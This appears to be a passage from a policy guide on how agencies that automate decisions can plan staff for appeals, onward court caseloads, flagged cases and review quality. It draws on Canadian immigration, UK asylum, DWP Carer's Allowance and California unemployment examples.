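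Ombudsmen in Britain also report rising demand. Councils and other public bodies say complaints have become longer and more numerous, and many staff blame chatbots, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’*. Australia's financial complaints authority and New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal describe similar patterns in The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. These are mostly impressions from people who handle the cases, so a planner can't get a growth rate from them.

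### What easier appeals gain

Some of the new cases have merit. In August 2026 a casual academic won the right to part-time employment at Macquarie University after an AI tool told him that he could bring a claim. According to Corrs Chambers Westgarth, he used AI to draft his documents and prepare for his employer's arguments. In another case that month, a man used AI to pursue a dismissal claim against the supermarket chain Aldi after being warned twice that it was likely to fail. He lost and had to pay A$1,230 in costs. Hatcher himself said that a tool that tells dismissed workers about the commission, its rules and its deadline improves access to justice.

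Additional appeals can correct more wrong decisions even as the overturn rate falls. Suppose appeals rise from 500 to 1,000 a week and the overturn rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent. The agency has twice the work, but reviewers correct 400 decisions a week instead of 300. Where few people appeal and most of them succeed, as in Medicare Advantage, making appeals easier could correct many more decisions before the overturn rate fell very far.

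### Low, central and high scenarios

A planner should staff for a range of appeal rates. The scenarios below start from the pilot of 500 notices and add growth. The central scenario adds 40 per cent, close to the recent yearly rises in British employment claims and judicial reviews. The high scenario adds 70 per cent, about what the Fair Work Commission saw over three years. British benefit appeals rose by 55 per cent in the year to spring 2026, between the two scenarios. Each internal review takes four hours, and the one case in five that goes on to a tribunal takes another ten, so an appeal takes six hours on average.

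| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate from the pilot | 3.4% | 5.0% | 7.3% |
| Growth after the pilot | None | 40% | 70% |
| Appeal rate to plan for | 3.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Appeals a week | 340 | 700 | 1,240 |
| Officers for appeals, fully occupied | 82 | 168 | 298 |
| Officers for the whole programme at 85% use | 379 | 480 | 633 |

The growth figures are judgements, and other agencies will have reasons to choose different ones. A pilot run in 2026 already includes people who use chatbots, so 40 per cent may be too high. But the table keeps the time per case fixed, and if longer filings added an hour to each internal review, the high scenario would need nearly 60 more officers.

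The agency in the example should have 480 trained officers in place before it sends 10,000 notices a week, 56 more than in the earlier calculation. It should also decide in advance whether to handle the high scenario by training people in other teams or by sending fewer notices. With 480 officers and appeals at the high rate, it could send about 7,600 notices a week. If appeals come in at the low rate, managers should check that people received and understood their notices before moving any officers to other work.

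## Work passed on to immigration tribunals and courts

The agency in the worked example pays for the officers who answer appeals, so a rise in appeals raises its own costs, but it doesn't pay for the judges. An agency can therefore clear its backlog by deciding faster and leave a separately funded tribunal or court with more cases than it can finish. Immigration cases in Canada and the UK followed this pattern after 2020. Canada's immigration department was using new software at the time, though nobody has shown how many court cases the software caused. In the UK, the extra decisions came mainly from hiring more caseworkers and simplifying their procedures.

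### Canada's Federal Court

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) decides applications for visas, permits, permanent residence and citizenship. The immigration lawyer Cédric Marin told CTV News (2026) that refused applicants often have no recourse except the Federal Court. A judge first reads the file and decides whether to grant leave, meaning permission for a hearing. If the applicant then wins, the application goes back to immigration officials, who may refuse it again.

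The Federal Court received about 6,400 immigration cases in 2020, 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News (2026). It had 44 judges throughout, so new cases per judge rose from about 145 in 2020 to about 640 in 2025. Global News' *Federal Court staff working weekends, vacations to keep up with cases* reported that in August 2026 Chief Justice Alan Diner expected 33,000 cases by the end of the year. He put the increase since 2020 at roughly 600 per cent, but a rise from 6,400 to 33,000 is an increase of a little over 400 per cent.

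#### What Chinook and the sorting tools do

Lawyers who blame automation often mention Chinook, a program based on Microsoft Excel that IRCC uses to display information about applicants. According to government documents, Chinook is meant to "simplify the visual representation" of that information. It does not use AI or recommend decisions.

IRCC uses separate AI and analytics tools to sort applications. They pick out "straightforward, low-risk files" so that officers can decide them sooner, and they write case summaries. According to Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, IRCC's AI strategy also lets tools match data, look for anomalies and recommend options, but not refuse an application or recommend refusing it. These tools could still affect refusals. An officer who knows that software left a file out of the low-risk group may read it more suspiciously, and one who works from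 a summary may miss a document that it omits.

Jacqueline Bonisteel, a lawyer in Ottawa, said refusals five years ago gave at least a brief explanation, but most now consist of "canned lines". IRCC refused a visitor visa to a client of Nalini Reddy, in Winnipeg, because the client's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The woman's partner is Canadian, but her children, other relatives and friends were all in the Philippines. Andrew Koltun won a judicial review for an Afghan refugee, but the second refusal repeated the reasons and the error from the first. His client went back to court and, after more than a year and a half, still had no hearing date.

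Applicants can't tell from a standard sentence whether the officer ignored their evidence, which is a reason to go to court. The sentence doesn't prove that the officer did, since many refusals rest on the same few grounds.

The immigration minister's press secretary, Taous Ait, replied that AI plays no role in decisions and that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review. Her statement and the lawyers' complaint could both be true if officers spend very little time on each refusal. Like the US Department of Veterans Affairs, IRCC could support its assurance by publishing how long officers spend on each one.

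#### Whether automation caused the rise

Ait gave other reasons for the increase. IRCC has received more applications than it has places for, and it has decided record numbers of them. More decisions will lead to more court cases even if the quality of the decisions stays the same. Canada has also lowered its immigration targets since 2024, and IRCC cut staff in 2025. Chatbots may have made court applications easier to write.

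Some of the new cases are mandamus applications, in which people ask the court to order IRCC to make a decision it has not yet made. Faster processing should reduce their number, so a planner needs to count them separately from challenges to refusals.

Zeynab Moayyed, a lawyer in Toronto, suggested another cause in Global News' *Lawyers unsure if extra funding can reduce massive caseload at Federal Court*. Lawyers used to contact visa office managers, who would reopen a case if an officer had made a mistake. This informal route closed as the new tools came in, and applicants turned to the court. If she is right, court cases rose alongside automation partly because IRCC had stopped correcting simple errors itself.

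Moving2Canada's comparison of court data is the closest thing to a test of whether IRCC's refusals got worse. Judges granted leave in roughly 9 to 12 per cent of cases in both 2020 and 2025, and that share might have risen if refusals had become much worse. But there were far more cases in 2025, so a steady share still means many more arguable ones. At 10 per cent, about 640 cases would have gone to a hearing in 2020 and about 2,800 in 2025. The comparison also leaves out how many refusals IRCC made, so it can't show whether a refusal in 2025 was more likely to be wrong.

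The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Standing Committee on Citizenship and Immigration (CIMM)* (2026) reports that the Federal Court overturned under 1 per cent of the board's asylum decisions. This figure does not apply to visa refusals, because the board is separate from IRCC and most of the court's immigration cases are not refugee matters.

IRCC finalised 2,011,375 applications in the first half of 2026, according to CIC News (2026), while the court received just over 14,000 immigration cases. That is about seven cases per 1,000 applications, including cases about delays and refugee board decisions. Without the same ratio for 2020, we can't tell whether applicants have become more likely to sue. But even one more case per 1,000 applications would add about 4,000 cases a year to a small court, nearly two thirds of its immigration caseload in 2020.

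A better test would track types of application for which the tools came into use at different times. Researchers would compare refusals, court cases and successful challenges for each type before and after the change, and check whether these increased first in the types where the tools were used first.

Bill C-12, a law passed in March 2026, has since added to the caseload. It bars people who claim asylum more than a year after first arriving from a hearing at the refugee board. They get a risk assessment instead, which they can challenge only in the Federal Court. By August the court had received more than 2,000 constitutional challenges to the law. The government had also written to about 30,000 claimants who might lose their hearing. If a tenth of them go to court, that will add 3,000 cases. The law came too late to explain the rise between 2020 and 2025, but it moved work to the court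 in the same way.

#### Longer deadlines and shorter hearings

The court's registry, which aims to process documents within 48 hours, now takes up to eight weeks. Marin said a decision on leave takes six to twelve months, up from one to three.

Applicants normally have 30 days to complete their application. An order in May 2025 added 45 days, for a total of 75 (Immigration.ca, 2025). In June 2026 the court extended the time again, "from 45 to 90 days" (Khan, 2026, *Federal Court notes ‘historic backlog’ in update to immigration case guidelines*). If this refers to the added days, applicants now have 120 days in all. The change spares judges many requests for extra time, but it does not give them more time to decide cases.

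*FedCt unveils new practice guidelines* (Schmitz, 2025) reports that the court also halved the standard hearing to 45 minutes for refused visitor visas, study permits and work permits, and limited written arguments to 20 pages. The time saved is modest because only about one case in ten gets a hearing. Even if all 2,800 hearings in the earlier estimate became 45 minutes shorter, each judge would save about 48 hours a year. Judges would still have to read the other 25,000 files to decide whether to grant leave.

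Extra funding for the court has come slowly. Diner's predecessor, Paul Crampton, told Law360 that the court's considerable efforts to obtain more had failed (*CBA urges new funding*). The latest federal budget provides C$58 million over four years, starting in 2027–28, six years after the caseload began to climb. Four courts will share the money, which must also cover translation and building work. Federal legal aid for immigration has grown from C$11.5 million a year to C$55 million, according to Western Standard's *Federal Court overwhelmed as immigration cases surge to record 30,000* (2026). IRCC's cost per decision includes neither the court funding nor the legal aid.

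### Faster asylum decisions in the UK

In 2022 the number of asylum applications awaiting a first decision from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reached a record 132,000. *The UK's asylum backlog* (Cuibus, Walsh and Sumption, 2026) describes how the ministry sped up its decisions. The ministry doubled its number of caseworkers within a year, to 2,500 at the start of 2024, and set them individual targets. It also simplified procedures across all its asylum teams. For most earlier applicants from Afghanistan, Eritrea, Libya, Sudan, Syria and Yemen, caseworkers used a questionnaire instead of an interview to decide the claim.

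These were changes to staffing and procedure, and none automated the decision. The tribunal still became overloaded, so planners should prepare for more appeals whenever decisions speed up, whatever the reason.

Weekly decisions per caseworker rose from 1.3 to 2.7 during a pilot of the simplified procedures in Leeds. In 2025, caseworkers nationally averaged 13 decisions a quarter, or one a week. The two figures may count different staff or decisions, but a planner who had multiplied the Leeds result by the number of caseworkers would have expected far too many decisions.

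The Home Office made about 108,000 first decisions in 2025, 63 per cent more than the year before. Its backlog fell by 46 per cent, from about 91,000 applications to 49,000. Over the same year, the backlog of asylum appeals rose from about 42,000 to 80,000, according to Right to Remain's *What we know so far about the new 24-week timetable*. The rise at the tribunal offset nearly all of the reduction at the Home Office, so the two backlogs together fell only from about 133,000 cases to 129,000.

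Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* gives a larger figure for the appeal backlog, 104,400. This figure probably counts people rather than appeals, because the 80,000 appeals involve about 105,000 people, including family members.

#### More refusals and weaker decisions

Refusals rose by 79 per cent in 2025, to 62,000 applications. Cuibus and colleagues' growth rates imply that caseworkers refused about 52 per cent of applications in 2024 and 57 per cent in 2025. The increase in decisions would have produced about four fifths of the extra refusals even if the refusal rate had stayed at 52 per cent. The fall in the grant rate accounts for the rest. In the view of Free Movement, an immigration law site, the Home Office lowered the grant rate deliberately.

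The IFS attributed about two thirds of the upward pressure on asylum appeals from 2017 to 2025 to more claims and a third to faster decisions. The refusal rate fell over the same period, which held appeals down.

Decision quality appears to have fallen. In 2023–24, 52 per cent of decisions met the Home Office's quality standard, down from 76 per cent two years earlier. In an audit published in early 2026, the UN Refugee Agency criticised caseworkers' training and found that some interviews had failed to establish key facts.

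The tribunal's overturn rate did not indicate this in advance. Appellants won 39 per cent of the cases that judges decided in 2025, compared with 45 to 50 per cent in most years since 2019. But appeals take more than a year on average, so many of the 2025 results concerned refusals from 2023 or 2024. A third of the appeals that closed in 2025 were withdrawn, up from 15 per cent in 2024. If both rates hold for the 80,000 open appeals, about 27,000 will be withdrawn and appellants will win about 21,000.

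The Home Office can close an asylum application as withdrawn if the applicant fails to answer letters within five days. Half of the applications withdrawn in the year to September 2023 later returned to the asylum system or ended in a grant of legal status.

#### Costs that returned to the Home Office

The Home Office houses asylum seekers who would otherwise be destitute, and must continue to do so during an appeal. At the end of 2025 about 107,000 people were receiving support, but only 64,000 were waiting for a first decision, so at least 43,000 (about 40 per cent) were past that stage. Cuibus and colleagues conclude that most of these people were waiting for appeals. The appeal backlog is now arguably the main obstacle to the government's promise to stop using hotels, according to a comment in LBC (2026).

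This gives the Home Office a financial reason to care about the tribunal's capacity. IRCC has a much weaker one, because many of the people challenging its decisions applied for visas from abroad and cost it nothing while they wait.

#### AI tools for judges

The tribunal received 32,000 immigration and asylum appeals of all kinds in the last quarter of 2025 and finished 14,000, according to EIN (2026), an immigration law information service. At that pace, its 139,000 open cases would take about two and a half years to clear even if no more arrived.

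Judges there may now use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Eastern Eye reports that it can index the evidence, build a timeline, list the points in dispute and fill in a decision template. Judges can also ask it whether a draft decision has missed any evidence. They must not use it to analyse the evidence, and they remain responsible for the ruling. Barristers and AI experts warn that the summaries may be unreliable. A judge who has to check each summary against the file may save little time, and each appeal still needs a hearing room and lawyers. In Canada, Diner has said his court will have to consider AI too, though not for making decisions.

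### Estimating the cases sent onward

Before an agency speeds up, it should write down how many additional cases it will send to other bodies. The basic calculation is:

*cases sent onward = planned decisions × share refused × challenges per refusal*

The Home Office's figures for 2024 would have given a good forecast of asylum appeals in 2025. In 2024 the Home Office refused about 52 per cent of applications, and the tribunal received about 1.08 asylum appeals for each refusal (the appeal figures include some other cases). The table applies those rates to the number of decisions made in 2025.

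| | 2024 | Forecast for 2025 | Actual 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | 66,000 | 108,000 | 108,000 |
| Refusals | 35,000 | 56,000 | 62,000 |
| Asylum appeals received | 37,000 | 61,000 | 63,000 |
| Appeals open at the end of the year | 42,000 | 77,000 | 80,000 |

The forecast assumes that the tribunal finishes 26,000 appeals, which is the number it actually finished. The forecast is close to the actual outcome partly by luck, because refusals rose more than expected while appeals per refusal fell. Still, anyone who knew how many decisions the Home Office planned could have predicted that appeals would far exceed the tribunal's capacity.

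To keep up in 2025, the tribunal would have had to finish about 2.4 times as many asylum appeals as it did. A smaller increase would have been enough if it had started earlier. The IFS estimates that about 35 per cent more capacity for immigration and asylum cases would have offset the rise in the backlog since 2021–22, though it doubts whether such an increase was feasible.

The agency should agree the estimate in writing with the tribunal or court, the ministry that funds it and the legal aid authority. It should set out:

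- The number of decisions planned each month, by type of case, with low, central and high figures for refusals and challenges.
- When the challenges will arrive, and how many cases the court will send back and then receive again.
- The time each case takes judges, registry staff, interpreters and the lawyers on both sides.
- The cost of housing or supporting people while they wait, and which body pays it.
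- The receiving body's current backlog, and how many cases it can realistically finish.
- The date by which additional judges and lawyers will be ready, and who pays for them if the estimate proves too low.

The body that receives this work may also lose capacity as demand rises. In the US, people filed 99,603 immigration appeals in fiscal year 2025, about twice as many as the year before, while the number completed fell by a fifth, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *All Appeals Filed, Completed, and Pending* (2026).

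An agency can send fewer cases onward by reconsidering refusals itself, as Bonisteel has urged IRCC to do. Most people in the UK who dispute a benefit decision have to ask for an internal review before they can appeal. The IFS calculates that if everyone who asked for a review of a disability benefit (PIP) decision had appealed directly, the tribunal would have received at least three times as many PIP appeals. But in 2025–26 reviewers left 74 per cent of the decisions unchanged, and fewer than half of the people affected went on to appeal. The IFS can't tell how many of the others would have won. An agency that relies on internal review to reduce a tribunal's caseload should check a sample of the cases that people drop, because the reduction may depend on people giving up.

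If the other bodies can't expand in time, the agency has to limit how many refusals it issues, but it doesn't have to slow every decision. The Home Office approved about 46,000 applications in 2025, and those people didn't need a tribunal hearing. Deciding the strongest applications first reduces the agency's backlog and creates few appeals, but the agency needs to keep enough caseworkers on the harder applications so that those applicants don't wait longer.

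## Matching the number of flagged cases to the staff who check them

Software often flags more cases than an agency's staff can check. If the agency can't hire enough people, it can leave the excess cases unchecked, act on them without a check, or change the system so it flags fewer. Britain's benefits department left about half of one group of flags unchecked for years while carers ran up debts. California stopped more than a million unemployment claims at once, and over half of them turned out to be valid.

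### Carer's Allowance alerts in Britain

Carer's Allowance is a benefit for people who look after a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. In 2024–25 it was worth £81.90 a week, and a carer could earn up to £151 a week after tax and certain expenses. Someone who earned £152 lost the whole allowance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept paying until it learned of the extra earnings, then asked for the money back. A carer who earned £1 over the limit every week for six months would owe about £2,130.

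Since 2018, DWP has received alerts based on HMRC payroll data when a carer's pay goes over the limit for Carer's Allowance. The alerts ignore expenses such as the cost of replacement care, so they don't prove an overpayment. According to the National Audit Office's *Carer’s Allowance* (2024), DWP received about 1.9 million alerts in 2022–23. It kept the 386,000 that involved the most money or seemed most likely to change a payment, and grouped them by person into 107,500 cases. Staff investigated 50,000 cases and found or prevented an overpayment in 12,600.

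| Year | Cases available | Cases checked | Share checked | Checks that found or prevented an overpayment | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 125,900 | 11,300 | 9% | 39% | 31 |
| 2019–20 | 91,100 | 35,100 | 39% | 38% | 51 |
| 2020–21 | 73,400 | 38,000 | 52% | 19% | 35 |
| 2021–22 | 95,700 | 46,100 | 48% | 29% | 71 |
| 2022–23 | 107,500 | 50,000 | 47% | 25% | 64 |
| 2023–24 (nine months) | 67,200 | 35,200 | 52% | 30% | 61 |

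DWP's system automatically deleted any case that nobody had investigated within 187 days, so the shortage of staff did not show up as an ever-growing backlog.

#### Why half the cases went unchecked

Government auditors found in July 2024 that DWP had set its staffing to meet a savings target, which it could do by checking about half the alerts. The checks cost £2.17 million in 2022–23, or about £43 a case, and DWP estimated that they saved £33 million, or about £660 a case. At the same pace and cost, checking the other 57,400 cases would have taken about 73 more staff and £2.5 million. Those cases were probably weaker, but checking them would have paid for itself if each had saved even a fifteenth as much.

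The amount carers owed rose from £150 million in 2018–19 to £253 million in 2021–22, then stayed level. Unchecked alerts don't explain all of that rise, because staff who check more cases also discover more existing debts. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, which suggests that DWP was finding overpayments earlier. The harm to an individual carer is clearer, since each week without a check could add another £81.90 to the debt. The charity Carers UK estimates that since 2019 DWP has overpaid carers at least £357 million because of their earnings.

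#### The review and the government's response

The National Audit Office had raised the problem years before in *Investigation into overpayments of Carer’s Allowance* (2019), which followed complaints from members of Parliament and a letter from a whistleblower. Six years later, Liz Sayce's review for the government, *Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025), still described the problem as "persistent – and repeatedly reported". She recommended that DWP check every alert within a fixed time.

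Ministers accepted this in the UK government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of Carer’s Allowance Overpayments* (2025). They had paid for extra staff in 2025–26 and said that DWP was moving towards handling each alert soon after it arrived. Sayce said in the government's *Government to accept key recommendations of Sayce review on Carer’s Allowance* that DWP had tackled the backlog of earnings data. By April 2026 the government had made about half of the changes she recommended, according to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website.

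DWP's guidance on averaging irregular earnings was a second fault, and more checking would not have prevented it. From 2015 to 2025, the guidance did not accurately reflect the law, so an officer who investigated an alert carefully could still have created a wrong debt. DWP is now reassessing more than 200,000 cases and expects to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers, according to its *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled*. The work will take around two years, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. Carers were still waiting on 19 October 2026, when a minister said in UK Parliament's *Carer's Allowance* (2026) that DWP already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases.

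### California's bulk stop of unemployment claims

California's Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, sent about 40 per cent of applications to staff for manual processing, often over a small mismatch in someone's identity details. Early in the pandemic its staff could process about 2,000 claims a day, but from May to July 2020 the department sent them 24,000 a day. The backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims that September. A team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022) by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

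Fraud was also rising sharply in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. In December 2020 EDD hired a company owned by Thomson Reuters to look for signs of fraud in nearly 10 million existing claims. It flagged 1.1 million, and EDD stopped paying them without warning. To restart payments, people had to prove their identity through an online service called ID.me. At least 600,000 of the flagged claims were valid.

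Some of the other 500,000 may have been valid. The Legislative Analyst's Office says some people with valid claims may have ignored EDD's identity checks because their benefits had already run out, or given up after trying to send documents. Reports at the time said 1.4 million accounts were suspended. The rush to verify identities caused further delays, according to ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*.

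People with valid claims waited several weeks for their payments to resume. At the average state benefit of about $330 a week, a four-week stop would have left someone $1,320 short. EDD couldn't have checked all the claims by hand first, because that would have taken 550 working days at 2,000 claims a day. But it could have warned people and given them 30 days to prove their identity while it kept paying them, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) suggests. Some fraudulent claims would then have drawn another month of benefits. EDD could have limited that cost by immediately stopping payments on the most suspicious claims and giving everyone else notice.

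#### Appeals over missing documents

The Legislative Analyst's figures on appeals cover a different group, the 3.4 million claims that EDD disqualified during the pandemic. Almost all were disqualified because people had not sent identity documents in time or staff had not processed them. Each field office held an estimated 450 pounds of unopened mail, and fewer than 1 per cent of callers reached an employee. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned EDD's decision in 78 per cent of those cases, or about 156,000.

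Nobody appealed the other 3.2 million denials. The legislature didn't know how many denials there were because EDD had reported only 705,000, the number based on eligibility rules, and left out those made for procedural reasons.

### Raising fewer flags

An agency can sometimes flag fewer cases without letting more errors through. EDD found that many applicants had written the day of their birth before the month, as people do in much of the world, and that it had been sending these claims to staff as mismatches. After it improved the online form, the mistakes and the delays they caused became less common. EDD also stopped automatically backdating claims in the federal programme. Backdating had allowed fraudsters to collect several thousand dollars in a first payment, and fraudulent claims fell sharply after it ended.

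DWP also reduced the number of cases its staff had to check. It had accumulated about 850,000 paper forms from HMRC about carers' National Insurance credits, which count towards a state pension. After it sifted out the forms that made no difference to the claimant, about 87,000 remained. It had earlier changed its rules for earnings alerts to deal better with fluctuating pay and one-off payments, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament. The changes cut the forecast number of alerts from 380,000 to 75,000. The auditors counted 125,900 available cases in 2018–19, so the forecast was too low if it used the same counting method.

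Messaging the person may also replace some of the investigation. In a three-month trial in 2024, DWP sent more than 3,500 texts telling carers they had gone over the earnings limit. Nearly 2,000 people replied, and DWP identified about 2,500 overpayments. Staff still had to deal with the replies, but an early message gives carers a chance to stop a debt from growing.

### Setting a confidence threshold

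If there are still more flagged cases than staff can check, the agency needs a rule for choosing which ones they see. Many systems estimate how likely each decision is to be right. The agency can set a confidence threshold, let the software decide the cases above it, and pass the rest to a person. Researchers call this abstention because the software leaves those cases undecided.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, state the condition that such a system has to meet:

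*arrivals × share passed to people < reviewers × cases each can handle*

This is the same as keeping the staff use rate below 100 per cent. In the worked example, where a review takes an hour and a half, 160 officers can review about 2,670 of the 10,000 weekly cases. They fall behind if the software passes them 30 per cent of cases, but have time to spare at 20 per cent.

The manager can cut the share of cases flagged for review from 30 to 20 per cent by lowering the confidence threshold from 90 to 80 per cent, but more wrong decisions then take effect without review. In this invented example, the software has at least 90 per cent confidence in 7,000 of the 10,000 cases and gets 150 of them wrong. It gets another 150 wrong among the 1,000 cases between 80 and 90 per cent, 250 among the 1,000 between 70 and 80 per cent, and 400 among the 1,000 below 70 per cent.

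| Officers review cases below | Cases reviewed | Officers needed, fully occupied | Wrong automatic decisions a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 3,000 | 180 | 150 |
| 80% confidence | 2,000 | 120 | 300 |
| 70% confidence | 1,000 | 60 | 550 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent saves 1,500 staff hours a week but doubles the number of wrong automatic decisions. Appeals use up some of the saved hours, at an average of six hours each in the earlier scenarios. If half of the 150 additional people who receive wrong decisions appeal, the agency loses 450 of those hours, compared with about 45 if one in twenty appeals.

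The agency could instead keep the 90 per cent threshold and take in fewer cases. At the 85 per cent staffing target, 160 officers could support about 7,600 cases a week. The agency could also use different thresholds for different outcomes, for example by letting the software approve claims at 80 per cent confidence but sending every refusal to an officer. Mistaken automatic decisions would then cost the agency money but would not deprive anyone of a benefit.

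### What researchers have tested

Singh and colleagues tested a more careful version of the threshold. For each case, their software lists the answers it can't rule out, such as "fraud" and "not fraud". The software decides the case if only one answer remains, and a person decides if both or neither remain. The user sets an error allowance. If it is 10 per cent, the correct answer should be on the list in at least 90 per cent of cases.

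Software that lists the correct answer in 90 per cent of cases on average can still miss it in most rare cases. When the software used a single allowance for all cases, the correct answer was on the list for only 30.5 per cent of the rare ones. Applying the allowance separately to rare and common cases raised this to 92.2 per cent, but it also raised the share of all cases that people had to review from 12.5 to 38.3 per cent. A version that also took account of how serious mistakes would be sent 71.9 per cent of cases to people for review. In the worked example of 10,000 cases a week, reviewing 38.3 per cent would require about 230 fully occupied officers, and reviewing 71.9 per cent would require about 430.

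The experiments used 15 public datasets, including credit-card fraud, loan defaults, hospital readmissions and truck breakdowns. None concerned benefit claims, and no real reviewers took part. In the main comparison, a review cost half as much as a false alarm and a twentieth as much as a missed case. The cost-controlled method reduced the average cost by 39 per cent compared with a fixed threshold set to minimise costs. The basic calculation assumed that reviewers never make mistakes, but in a further test the method still reduced costs as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18 per cent of the time.

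The paper states the capacity condition but doesn't test it, since its experiments varied the price of a review without limiting the number of reviewers or simulating a queue. When there are too few reviewers, Singh and colleagues propose raising the error allowance so that fewer cases reach them. This weakens the guarantee for everyone, much as lowering a threshold does. It can also stop reducing the number of reviews, because a larger allowance removes answers from the lists. Cutting a list from two answers to one saves a review, but cutting it from one to none creates a review.

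The paper's workload figures also need care. According to the text, one way of adjusting the confidence estimates reduced the share of cases passed to people, but the results table shows that share rising from about 26 to 41 per cent for the same type of model. The earlier studies of software that responds to reviewers' queues dealt mainly with content moderation. A benefits agency would therefore have to test any such rule on its own past cases, with its own officers, before relying on it.

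### Ranking cases by the harm a check can prevent

A threshold treats a doubtful £90 debt and a doubtful £9,000 debt alike. Ranking takes account of what is at stake and how long the check will take:

*priority = chance of error × harm if wrong × chance that review corrects it ÷ staff hours*

The invented cases below assume that a review always corrects the error.

| Case | Chance of error | Wrongful debt | Hours to check | Expected harm avoided per hour |
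|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short job | 40% | £300 | 1 | £120 |
| One long job | 10% | £5,000 | 2 | £250 |
| Several employers | 25% | £2,000 | 5 | £100 |

An officer who ranked cases only by the software's confidence would start with the short job, where the software is most likely to be wrong. Ranking by harm per hour puts the long job first and the person with several employers last. If higher-ranked cases keep arriving, nobody will ever reach her file, so the agency needs a maximum wait after which an officer checks a case regardless of its rank. The agency also has to decide how to value harm, since a £300 debt can do more damage to someone without savings than a £2,000 debt to someone with a steady income.

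The result depends on whose losses the agency counts. DWP ranked its alerts by value and by the likelihood of changing a payment, which suited a target for savings. A ranking meant to protect carers would put new alerts first. Checking a new alert now instead of in six months could spare a carer a debt of £2,130. If another carer has already run up the same debt and since stopped working, a check may recover money for DWP but can't prevent any of the debt.

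### Random samples of the unchecked cases

Thresholds and rankings both depend on the software's estimate of how likely each decision is to be wrong. If an employer reports a three-month job as lasting all year, the software may get the decisions wrong for everyone who worked there and still rate those decisions as unlikely to be wrong. Their cases go to the bottom of the ranking, no officer opens them, and the estimate never improves. To find such errors, the agency has to check a random sample of the decisions the software made alone.

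Suppose the agency in the example uses the 80 per cent threshold and checks 200 of the 8,000 automatic decisions each week. The checks take 300 hours a week and bring the use rate of its 160 officers to about 83 per cent. After ten weeks, the officers have found 75 errors in 2,000 decisions, a rate of 3.75 per cent. The Wilson formula gives an interval of 3.0 to 4.7 per cent, or about 240 to 370 wrong decisions a week. If one employer's records had caused 200 errors over those ten weeks, about five would appear in the sample, perhaps enough for someone to notice the pattern.

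A random sample can also show how much the flags miss. In 2019 DWP used one to estimate that 5.2 per cent of Carer's Allowance spending was overpaid. At that rate, overpayments in 2023–24 would have been about £190 million, but DWP identified only £59 million in new overpayments that year. The comparison is rough because the £59 million leaves out DWP's own errors and debts under £65, and may include payments from earlier years. By 2025 the estimated rate had fallen to 3.9 per cent. According to Carers UK, DWP credits the earnings alerts for the fall, but Carers UK argues that the rate could have been far lower if the government had acted earlier.

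California's finding of one fraud per 500 flagged claims needs a similar comparison. If staff had checked a random sample of unflagged claims and also found one fraud in 500, the flags would have been no better than chance. The Legislative Analyst's Office has proposed that the State Auditor and appeals judges together review a random sample of denied claims. The judges could then assess denials that nobody had appealed, under the same law they apply at hearings.

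## Keeping each review thorough as volume rises

Officers can begin to routinely approve cases in a hurry while the agency still reports that a person checks every case. In the worked example, 180 fully occupied officers do 3,000 reviews a week, spending an hour and a half on each. If the software sends them 6,000 cases a week, they have 45 minutes for each.

Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and officers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they have enough time but only 40 per cent when they hurry. With 3,000 cases and enough time, they catch 240 errors and miss 60. If volume doubles to 6,000 and they have to hurry, they still catch 240 but miss 360. A manager who counts only corrections sees no change, although six times as many wrong decisions get through.

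*Flow-by-Flow*, the source of the earlier backlog formula, cites evidence of this from patent offices. Promoted examiners get fewer hours for each application. They then search less and grant more patents, and a larger share of those patents is invalid. Granting is probably quicker for an examiner, since a refusal needs reasons. In a benefits agency, the quicker choice is usually to accept what the software proposes.

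### Why officials follow the software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence of it in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. Its strength appears to depend on the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, cites a 2008 experiment in which it did and a 2022 experiment in which it had the opposite effect. The effect may therefore depend on the task.

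Results also depend on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did work like their own, and all four studies that found no bias used such experts. Experienced officials may therefore be less prone to automation bias than the typical experiment suggests. But officials with a long queue and a weekly target have a reason to finish quickly, as the online workers did.

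### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

In one experiment, people checking figures attributed to an AI system accepted more wrong ones when they had to correct any error they flagged. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide figures supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers controlled the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly assigned people to eight versions of the task, half of which required the correction.

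A bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI, measured a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. Each person checked only ten figures, so the experiment can't show how well an officer performs at the end of a full day.

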